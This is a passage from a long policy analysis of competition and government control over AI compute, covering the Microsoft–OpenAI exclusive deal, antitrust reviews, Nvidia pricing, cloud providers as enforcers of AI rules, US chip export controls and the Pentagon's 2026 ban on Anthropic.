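Someone assessing an exclusive deal has to decide what market it affects, how much of that market it ties up, whether rivals have alternatives, whether anyone has been harmed, and whether the benefits outweigh any harm. The choice of market can decide the case. In 1961 the US Supreme Court considered a Florida power company's 20-year contract to buy all the coal for one of its plants from a single supplier. Lower courts had looked at demand for coal in Florida and refused to enforce the contract. The Supreme Court looked instead at everyone the region's coal producers could sell to, found that the contract tied up less than 1% of that market, and allowed it.

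Microsoft's deal affected at least three markets. Cloud companies compete to supply labs with compute and to sell AI models to businesses, and Microsoft and OpenAI also compete for chatbot users. The deal could have been harmful in one of these markets but not in another.

### Measuring the share tied up

In 2001, an American appeals court wrote in a case against Microsoft that an exclusive deal usually has to cover roughly 40% or 50% of a market to break the law. European Union rules generally exempt supply agreements if neither company has more than 30% of its market. A duty to buy from one supplier normally qualifies only if it lasts five years or less.

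OpenAI's 10% to 15% share of the world's AI compute is well below these thresholds, but its share would be higher in a more narrowly defined market. For illustration, if independent labs, including OpenAI, used 30% of the world's AI compute and OpenAI used 12%, OpenAI would account for 40% of their compute.

OpenAI's share of model sales was higher, at least at first. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI received 50% of business spending on model APIs in 2023 and 25% by mid-2025. The exclusive right to sell its models was therefore most likely to hurt rival clouds in 2023.

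Several exclusive deals can together shut out a newcomer even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose the labs buy 100 units of compute and a new cloud company needs to sell 20 to cover its costs. One exclusive deal for 30 units leaves 70 to compete for, but three such deals leave only 10. Large minimum commitments can have the same effect without an exclusivity clause. If a lab needs 60 units and has already promised to pay one supplier for 50, other suppliers can compete for only 10.

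### Checking the alternatives

Rival cloud companies didn't need OpenAI's business to fill their data centres during the shortage. One cloud company that the FTC studied wrote in 2023 that it was turning away a growing number of startups because it didn't have enough GPUs. But rivals could still lose a leading lab's help in improving their chips. One company said internally that it valued its partnership partly because the lab would not train only on a competitor's chips.

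In early 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, a business that wanted the best model through a cloud company had to use Microsoft's Azure. It could also buy access directly from OpenAI, but the models ran on Microsoft's machines either way. Once Anthropic's models became good enough, cloud companies that couldn't sell OpenAI's had a reasonable substitute. Amazon and Google both sold Anthropic's models, and Google also had its own.

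OpenAI had the fewest alternatives. Until January 2025 it needed Microsoft's permission to get compute elsewhere, and Microsoft sold a competing product. The refusal test is a way to judge when a supplier gains from holding back a rival, but if Microsoft had held OpenAI back, it would also have lost some of its share of OpenAI's revenue.

### Looking for harm

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025. *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by their law firm, Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft restricted OpenAI's supply of compute while preparing its own Copilot products, and that this made OpenAI's services more expensive, slower and less capable. The subscribers' main evidence is that the price OpenAI charged for tokens fell by 80% as soon as Microsoft let it buy compute from Google in June 2025.

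The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI gave another explanation. It cut the price of one model, o3, by 80% that month and said it had found a more efficient way to run the model. Epoch AI has also estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance can fall by a factor of 9 to 900 in a year, so a fall by a factor of 5 was not unusual.

A better test would compare OpenAI's prices with those of labs whose supply of compute had not changed. Suppose OpenAI's price fell from 10 to 2 while the other labs' prices fell from 10 to 3 over the same months. At most 1 point of OpenAI's 8-point drop could be due to the Google deal. The complaint does compare OpenAI with DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that started a price war in early 2025, and says OpenAI's models cost 136 to 200 times as much as competitors'. But the models differed in quality and in what they cost to run, so Microsoft can't have been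 the only reason for the gap.

The plaintiffs' subscriptions cost about $20 a month both in 2023 and when they sued. Any harm to them must therefore have come from a worse service rather than a higher price, and slow responses or a delayed feature are hard to value. An ordinary shortage would have caused similar problems, and Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". The plaintiffs would need to show that Microsoft withheld compute it could have supplied.

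Microsoft called the case devoid of fact and economic sense, according to *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025). It also argued that the subscribers had agreed to arbitration, a private alternative to court, in OpenAI's terms of use. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that Microsoft told a hearing in April 2026 that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative, but the judge questioned its arbitration argument.

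In September the judge dismissed the antitrust claim and refused to send the case to arbitration, leaving the subscribers with a narrower case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal doesn't show that the exclusive deal was harmless, because at this stage a judge rules on what the plaintiffs alleged, without hearing evidence from both sides.

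### Weighing the benefits

Microsoft's best defence of its exclusive deal with OpenAI is the supercomputer it built for the lab. In 2020 few other customers wanted a machine of that size, and Microsoft might not have built it if OpenAI had been free to leave. This argument weakened as demand grew. One cloud company in the FTC study said its partnership carried little risk, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the lab failed to pay. The report doesn't name the company, but by 2023 Microsoft could have done the same with most of its GPUs.

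An assessor could reasonably conclude that the exclusive supply deal made sense in 2019 and did little harm to other cloud companies, which had more customers than they could serve. The exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models is harder to defend, especially in 2023, because it covered about half the market and rivals had no equally good model to offer. The supply deal probably did the most harm to OpenAI and its customers in 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft was short of capacity and OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission to use other suppliers. Microsoft did grant an exception for Oracle, and OpenAI had agreed to the terms, so the supply deal may have been harmful but legal.

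### What American officials found

The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. It used its power to demand internal documents, so its staff could see terms that outsiders couldn't.

At least one lab had agreed not to release a model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. It also couldn't keep a much better version for itself to attract customers. Terms like these protect the cloud company's sales even if the lab is free to work with other cloud companies. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

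The staff warned that the partnerships could limit other labs' access to compute and make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said that doing so would require evidence from other companies in the market.

The FTC published its report on 17 January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration (Squire Patton Boggs, *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, 2025). Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak agreed with only part of it (Troutman, 2025). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman on 20 January. Microsoft gave up its exclusive supply right the next day, which made part of the report out of date.

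### Reviews in Britain and Europe

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. In March 2025 it also decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It believed Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. The authority therefore never had to decide whether the exclusive terms had harmed competition. This is a weakness of using merger law against partnerships, because a supplier can restrict a lab's choices without controlling it.

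A separate British inquiry into cloud services found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market. It also found that fees and technical obstacles made it hard for customers to switch, and recommended that the authority consider special rules for both companies.

The European Commission likewise concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but asked further questions about the exclusivity. In November 2025 it began an investigation, which it aimed to finish in about a year, into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act and so face stricter rules. Another European law, the Data Act, is due to ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers from January 2027. This will help businesses that want to move their data, but it won't release a lab from a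 promise to spend billions of dollars with one supplier.

The OECD notes that competition authorities in its member countries have taken little enforcement action over AI compute so far. It recommends making merger rules flexible enough to cover partnerships and the hiring of a startup's key staff, since such deals can fall below the thresholds at which companies have to notify the authorities.

### Nvidia and discounts for loyalty

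A supplier can discourage customers from using its rivals without signing an exclusive contract. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators and Nvidia charges 30 for each, with 10% off the whole order if the customer buys at least 95. Buying all 100 from Nvidia costs 2,700. If the customer buys 20 from AMD, it loses the discount and pays Nvidia 2,400 for the other 80. To win the order for those 20, AMD would have to charge no more than 15 each, half of Nvidia's normal price.

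According to press reports in 2024, the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised customers that also bought from competitors. Nvidia said it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them. French investigators had searched its local offices the year before. During a shortage, a supplier could penalise a customer by delivering later instead of charging more, which would be harder to prove.

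Other cases have concerned Nvidia's acquisitions. In 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The FTC's main argument, as Aguirre explains, was that Nvidia could deny those competitors access to the designs. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. In September 2025 China's competition regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law, in a case about the conditions attached to its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The finding came during a trade dispute over chips, so China may have had reasons other than competition for pursuing the case.

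### The case that compute is competitive

*Compute for Gen AI* (2025), a study by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, argues that regulators should not rush to intervene. Amazon's cloud business, which would be subject to any new rules, paid for the study. The consultancy says that clients choose the question but that the conclusions are its own.

It found more than 100 companies offering compute for AI, including neoclouds whose revenue was more than doubling each year. The rent for GPUs often used for AI had fallen from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. It also cited a Google Cloud survey in which 93% of companies developing or using AI got compute from more than one source.

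These figures show that small and medium-sized customers had plenty of choice, but they are weaker evidence about a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place. Copenhagen Economics acknowledges that it can't tell whether all the suppliers are real substitutes, or whether competition is weaker for training large models than for other work. The 93% figure also includes companies that buy almost everything from one cloud and a little from another.

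A footnote in the study supports the opposite case, citing an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 75% of the public cloud market but nearly 96% of its new AI projects. The estimate suggests that the three were even stronger in AI than in cloud services generally, though it excludes companies' own machines and may count a small project the same as a large one.

The consultants finished their research in June 2025, before the latest shortage. They thought competition was getting stronger partly because prices were falling, which was one of their main reasons. GPU rents rose in early 2026, so an assessor could no longer rely on that evidence. Higher rents don't by themselves prove that competition is weak, because they can attract new suppliers. But the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute has also grown since early 2024.

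## Making compute owners enforce public rules

A few companies own most of the world's compute. This worries competition authorities, but it is useful to officials who want to enforce rules on AI, because they need only a few companies to cooperate. The companies' data centres are large enough to see from space, and they can disconnect a customer much faster than a court can stop the customer. A government that supervised AI developers directly would have to find them all and then rely mostly on what they said about themselves.

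*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments already use airlines this way to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks to check customers and prevent money laundering.

| Role | What the cloud company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models and data centres from theft and attack | Stops an intruder from copying a model |
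| Keeping records | Logs who used how much compute | Helps investigators trace a model after an accident |
| Verifying | Checks who its customers are and some of what they do | Confirms that a customer reported a large training run |
| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off customers that break the rules | Refuses to run a model that lacks a required licence |

A cloud company already has much of the information it would need to enforce public rules, because it has to bill its customers and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues think it could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or serving users, and measure how much compute the work took. The same records could help check whether labs were keeping agreements to slow development. But the company couldn't tell what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without seeing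 the customer's code and data.

Verification begins with a know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to identify its customers and, in some versions, to find out what they are doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules.

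### When checking customers pays

A cloud company has to pay for the checks, and it also loses the profit from customers it turns away. If it cares only about money, it will comply when

p × F > c + L

where p is the chance that the government catches it breaking the rule, F is the penalty, c is the cost of checking, and L is the lost profit.

Suppose the chance of getting caught is 0.1, the checks cost $2 million and the lost profit is $20 million. The penalty then has to exceed $220 million. If the government could catch half of all violators, a penalty above $44 million would be enough.

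The lost profit depends on the market. In a shortage, another customer soon takes the capacity. If that customer replaced $18 million of the lost $20 million, the penalty would only have to exceed $40 million. In a glut, the machines would stand idle and neoclouds with large debts would most need tenants, so a rule that works in 2026 may stop working.

Penalties are sometimes too low. US law generally caps the civil fine for an illegal export at twice the value of the sale. A chip seller with a 70% gross margin therefore earns $0.70 per dollar of sales and risks a fine of up to $2, so breaking the rule is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 35%. The government can also bring criminal charges or take away a company's right to export, which most sellers would fear more than the fine.

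Some companies are also too small for very large fines to deter. A neocloud worth $100 million can't lose more than $100 million, however large the fine. With the same costs of $22 million, it will comply only if the chance of getting caught is above 22%. Better detection will improve compliance at companies like this more than heavier penalties will.

Banks have had similar rules for decades, and some have still neglected them to save money. TD Bank pleaded guilty in an American money-laundering case in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said the bank had held down spending on its controls while its business grew.

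### Customers who move to the laxest provider

Some of the lost profit comes from customers the rule isn't meant to stop. These lawful customers leave because they dislike the delay or don't want to describe their work. Suppose they account for $12 million of the $20 million. If every other cloud company ran the same checks, they would have no reason to leave. The lost profit would fall to $8 million, and the penalty would only have to exceed $100 million.

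One lax provider can undermine this kind of enforcement. If nine out of ten cloud companies check their customers, those with something to hide will look for the tenth. They may pay more, and the tenth company may run out of machines, but they could still get much of the compute they wanted. Heim and colleagues worry most about customers turning to countries with laxer rules, and say their scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

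### A competitor as inspector

If Google had to inspect Anthropic for the government, it would have reason to be too strict because it competes with Anthropic, and reason to be too lenient because it is also Anthropic's supplier and part-owner.

Strict enforcement could help Google's own models. A supplier can sometimes profit by delivering a rival's chips late, and it could blame the delay on a security review, which the rival would find hard to disprove. But if Google reported a violation and the government stopped one of Anthropic's training runs, Google could lose both rent and the value of its shares in Anthropic.

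Google would also have to inspect its own lab. Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its own work as internal use. They expect little effect on competition, because only very large customers would face the checks. But those customers include labs that compete with their own cloud providers, so the providers would have a conflict of interest in the cases that matter most.

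A rule with a fixed threshold, such as a set amount of compute, gives the inspector less room to favour anyone. The cloud company could also send its records straight to the government without showing them to its AI researchers.

### Giving American buyers priority

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Export rules depend on the companies that make, sell and rent out chips, but those companies want different things from the rules. Nvidia wants to sell in China and fears that its customers there will switch permanently to Chinese chips. Hyperscalers want to get Nvidia's chips first but don't want more checks on their foreign data centres. Labs want more compute and compete with Chinese labs. Security officials want to limit what China's armed forces and AI companies can do, and they don't lose revenue if a sale falls through.

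In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act. It would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Suppose Nvidia has ten chips left, and American buyers offer 30 for each while Chinese buyers offer 36. Nvidia can sell to the Chinese buyers or make the Americans match their price. If a rule lets the Americans buy at 30 instead, Nvidia earns 60 less. Such a rule moves money from Nvidia to its American customers, whatever it does for national security.

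The companies mostly took the sides this example would predict. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials from Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist, because it never deprived American customers to serve others. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, supported by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

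### Paying the government for permission

The Trump administration has also allowed some sales to China in return for money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration later arranged to collect the money as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing.

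In January 2026 the Commerce Department added conditions on chip exports to China that resemble a weak version of the GAIN AI Act. Sellers had to certify that American buyers wouldn't face shortages, and could send China no more than half as much computing power as they sold in the United States.

A payment on chip sales gives the government a financial interest in approving the sales it regulates, and it doesn't make the chips safer in the buyer's hands. On $10 billion of H200 sales, the government would receive $2.5 billion. A seller with a 70% gross margin would keep $4.5 billion in gross profit after the payment, so it would still want to sell.

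Neither side has earned much so far. Nvidia has said the licences it received in May attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, but it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

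### Renting chips from abroad

A ban on shipping chips to China doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them in another country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued a rule to address this (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about a four-hundredth of the computing power at Colossus 1. BIS counts linked data centres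 together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across them.

Under the knowledge test, a seller that honestly doesn't know who will use the chips doesn't need this licence, which on its own would give sellers a reason not to ask. US export law weakens that incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A seller that ignores obvious warning signs therefore still takes a legal risk, but one that asks fewer questions may be harder to convict.

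Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may find it harder to buy American chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS considers diversion likely. Buyers headquartered in the United States are generally exempt, although the seller has to report the transaction. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud can't. This may be sensible if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

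Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He still supported measures to remove bad customers, but didn't yet know how much business he would lose because of the rule.

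The administration may not have agreed on the rule easily. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. Sources quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had been speaking several times a day to officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. CBS News also reports that Teter helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, through the Semiconductor Industry Association, to protect the industry's sales to China. Neither report shows that Nvidia's contacts are why other departments wrote the rule.

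### Chips that report their location

Officials can also try to check where chips are after they leave the factory. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software checks chips' locations using server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a message to a chip and its reply take four milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

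CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia hasn't moved to China, but not which building it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a regulator worried about remote access still needs know-your-customer checks.

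On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Making partner status depend on monitoring could work better than a fine, because Nvidia can check far more often than a government inspector and a neocloud that loses its status during a shortage may struggle to replace its supply of chips.

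The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1 alone. It can also show a customer's whole fleet and the condition of its machines. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, so neoclouds will want to know how much of this information Nvidia can see and what it may do with it.

### Where each side stood in late 2026

Congress returned to the subject in 2026 with three bills, which Faisal describes. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chip-making equipment and give allied countries 150 days to adopt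 similar controls.

Lawmakers added the bills to the annual defence bill in July. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government also objected, on behalf of ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, led a letter asking Congress to leave out the tracking bill. The letter warned that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology would make foreign buyers stop trusting it.

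| | What it wants | What it has supported or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chinese sales and customers who stay with its chips | Lobbied with AMD in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*; now supports the remote-access rule and priority for American and allied buyers |
| Hyperscalers | More of Nvidia's chips and few checks abroad | Amazon and Microsoft supported priority for American buyers in 2025; Google belongs to the trade group that opposed tracking in 2026 |
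| Labs | More compute and weaker Chinese competition | Anthropic stayed out of the industry's campaign against the bills; OpenAI belongs to the trade group |
| Security-minded lawmakers | Less advanced compute in China | Senators from both parties support all three bills |
| White House | Security, but also exports of American technology | Helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025; the administration issued the remote-access rule in 2026 |

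A company may belong to a trade group without agreeing with every letter the group sends, so the table is weaker evidence about Google and OpenAI than about the others.

Nvidia announced its new position the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees. Prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had helped to smuggle chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

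Nvidia's change of mind fits the compliance condition. Investigators were now looking closely at its customers, and Congress was ready to impose stricter rules, so both the chance of detection and the likely penalty had risen. Nvidia would also lose little revenue by complying, because other customers were waiting for the chips. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would hire an executive to lead its compliance work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, this person will report to both Huang and the board. A compliance chief who answered only to the chief executive would find it harder to refuse a large sale.

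Senator Banks, unconvinced, said at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support the idea. By 9 December the three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

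### Whether controls help Chinese chip makers

Opponents argue that the controls will help China in the long run. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. The buyers will also adapt their software to those chips, and may not return to Nvidia.

Suppose the controls keep 100 units of compute a year out of China for three years, but the extra business helps Chinese chipmakers produce 50 more units a year from then on. China would need six more years to make up the 300 units it lost. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most would favour the controls, while someone worried about the 2030s might not.

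The main disagreement is over what limits Chinese production. If Chinese chip makers lack customers and money, controls on Nvidia help them. If they lack advanced equipment and memory, more orders won't produce many more chips. This is one reason supporters of the chip controls also want the MATCH Act.

China's response to looser rules is evidence against part of the objection. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, so China seems determined to build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips. But the earlier controls may have made it more determined. So far they seem to have kept China short of compute, since its companies own only a small share of the world's total.

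### Making safety profitable

A government can try to make good behaviour more profitable for companies instead of punishing them for breaking rules. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that rigid rules are unlikely to keep up with AI. It calls for companies to bear more of the costs of unsafe AI and receive more of the benefits of safe AI.

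Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a company's incentive to make its models secure depends on who its customers are. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so a company that sells to them has a reason to make its models secure. Selling to consumers gives it less reason, because they often can't judge a model's safety and the harm may fall on somebody else. Models used only inside a company have no outside customers, so Gertz and Kilcrease want companies to tell the government about the most serious risks from that use.

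Their other proposals would increase the pressure from customers, investors and insurers. Companies would have to publish more about their safety, and Congress would settle in advance who pays when AI causes harm. Insurers could then charge careless companies more, and the government could buy only from companies that met its standards. The government could also attach basic safety and security conditions when it approves new AI infrastructure. This would affect compute owners most directly, because a developer needs approval before it can build and so has a strong reason to agree to the conditions.

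Some of these incentives will be weak. Insurers need a record of past losses to set their prices, and the worst AI accidents may have no precedent. During a shortage, customers can't easily turn down a supplier with poor security, since they may not find another.

Gertz and Kilcrease also warn that one AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. In the compliance condition, a penalty counts only to the extent that the company expects the government to impose it. If officials would not punish a hyperscaler half the time, because hospitals and banks depend on its cloud, the penalty needed in the first example doubles from $220 million to $440 million.

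### Comparing the remedies

The first example can also show how much each remedy might help. The figures are illustrative.

| Remedy | What changes | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $220 million |
| Shared standards | Lawful customers stay, so lost profit falls from $20 million to $8 million | $100 million |
| Outside auditors | Chance of detection rises from 0.1 to 0.3; checks cost $4 million | $80 million |
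| Liability | A provider that doesn't check has a 2% chance of paying $500 million in damages | $120 million |
| Paying for compliance | Providers that check receive $12 million | $100 million |
| Shared standards and outside auditors | Both changes above | $40 million |

Shared standards work only where they apply, so either governments must agree on them or a supplier such as Nvidia must impose them on its customers everywhere. They can also favour large companies, which can more easily pay for a compliance department.

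Auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could pay for audits of cloud companies in the same way, by charging all the companies a fee.

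An advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to inspect anyone. But the victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model and then to the cloud company that ran it, and a small neocloud might be bankrupt before they won. Requiring it to carry insurance would solve the bankruptcy problem, if an insurer would sell it a policy.

Paying companies to comply can be wasteful, since some would have run the checks anyway. A government can offer faster licences instead of money. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

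## Preparing for a government that blocks or compels supply

A government can forbid a company to supply something, or order it to do so. A contract between a lab and a cloud company offers little protection, because a lawful order overrides it. Anyone who depends on a data centre should therefore treat governments as having control rights over it, even though they haven't signed a contract and don't own any of the equipment.

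### Listing who can stop a site

For each site, a buyer can ask which government could block access to the chips, the operator, the building or the model. The buyer can also ask how much warning that government would give and where the work could go.

| What stops | Who could stop it | Notice in a recent case | Where the work could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States, for Nvidia's; also countries that manufacture them, such as Taiwan | 90 days, for existing data centres that serve Chinese companies | Another type of chip, if the software runs on it |
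| Operator | Its home government, and any other government whose rules it follows | Less than a week, when Microsoft cut off an Indian refiner | An operator from another country |
| Building | The country where it stands | Depends on local law | A site in another country |
| Model | The lab's home government | None, in June 2026 | Another lab's model, or one the customer runs itself |

The notice period can matter as much as the chance of an order. Suppose a company earns $2 million a day from a site and would need 90 days to move the work. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government stops the site without warning, the expected loss is 5% of $180 million, or $9 million a year. With 60 days' notice, the company would lose only 30 days' revenue, for an expected loss of $3 million a year. A standby site that cut the move to 20 days would reduce the expected loss by $7 million a year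 if there were no notice, but by only $3 million with 60 days' notice. If the standby site cost $5 million a year, it would be worth having only if the company expected no notice.

### The Pentagon bans Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

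The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders. It also protects the company from paying damages if obeying makes it break another contract. If the government used the law to take over rented accelerators, the tenant would therefore bear much of the cost.

Hegseth chose the ban. Companies that sold to both Anthropic and the military then received three different accounts of what they had to do.

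| Date | Document | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's post on X | Companies doing business with the military must stop all commercial activity with Anthropic |
| 4 March | Formal letter to Anthropic | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems |
| 5 March | Internal Pentagon memo | Remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and write the ban into defence contracts |

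Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made them choose between selling to the Pentagon and renting compute to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed such a broad ban, but it never withdrew the post. The judge noted that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban by quietly denying contracts to companies that ignored it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), read the formal letter much more narrowly, telling customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

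### How the cloud companies responded

The three cloud companies adopted the narrow reading. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google said it understood it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, its programming service GitHub and its AI platform for everyone except the Pentagon. Amazon kept selling Claude through its Bedrock and GovCloud services.

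Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court, arguing that the ban would hurt contractors that had built Claude deeply into their products, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026). The Pentagon had given itself six months to phase out Claude but had given its contractors no such period, Firstpost reports. Microsoft wrote in its brief that without a court order it would have to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations", as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026).

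Suppose a cloud company earns 10 a year from a lab and 4 from the military, including 1 from products that use the lab's model. A narrow ban puts only that 1 at risk, and the company can save some of it by switching to another model. A broad ban makes the company choose between the lab's 10 and the military's 4. It would keep the lab if only the military revenue were at stake, but would drop it if it feared losing all its government work and that work were worth 12.

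The three companies probably had good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, judging by the real figures. The main military cloud contract, which they and Oracle signed in 2022, is worth up to $9 billion in total, while Anthropic has since promised to spend an average of about $34 billion a year with the three of them combined. The comparison is rough because they also sell the military other things. But their interests matched Anthropic's mainly in keeping the ban narrow. They had less reason to care who won the argument over surveillance and weapons, since Google and Microsoft could offer the Pentagon other models.

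### Two courts, two answers

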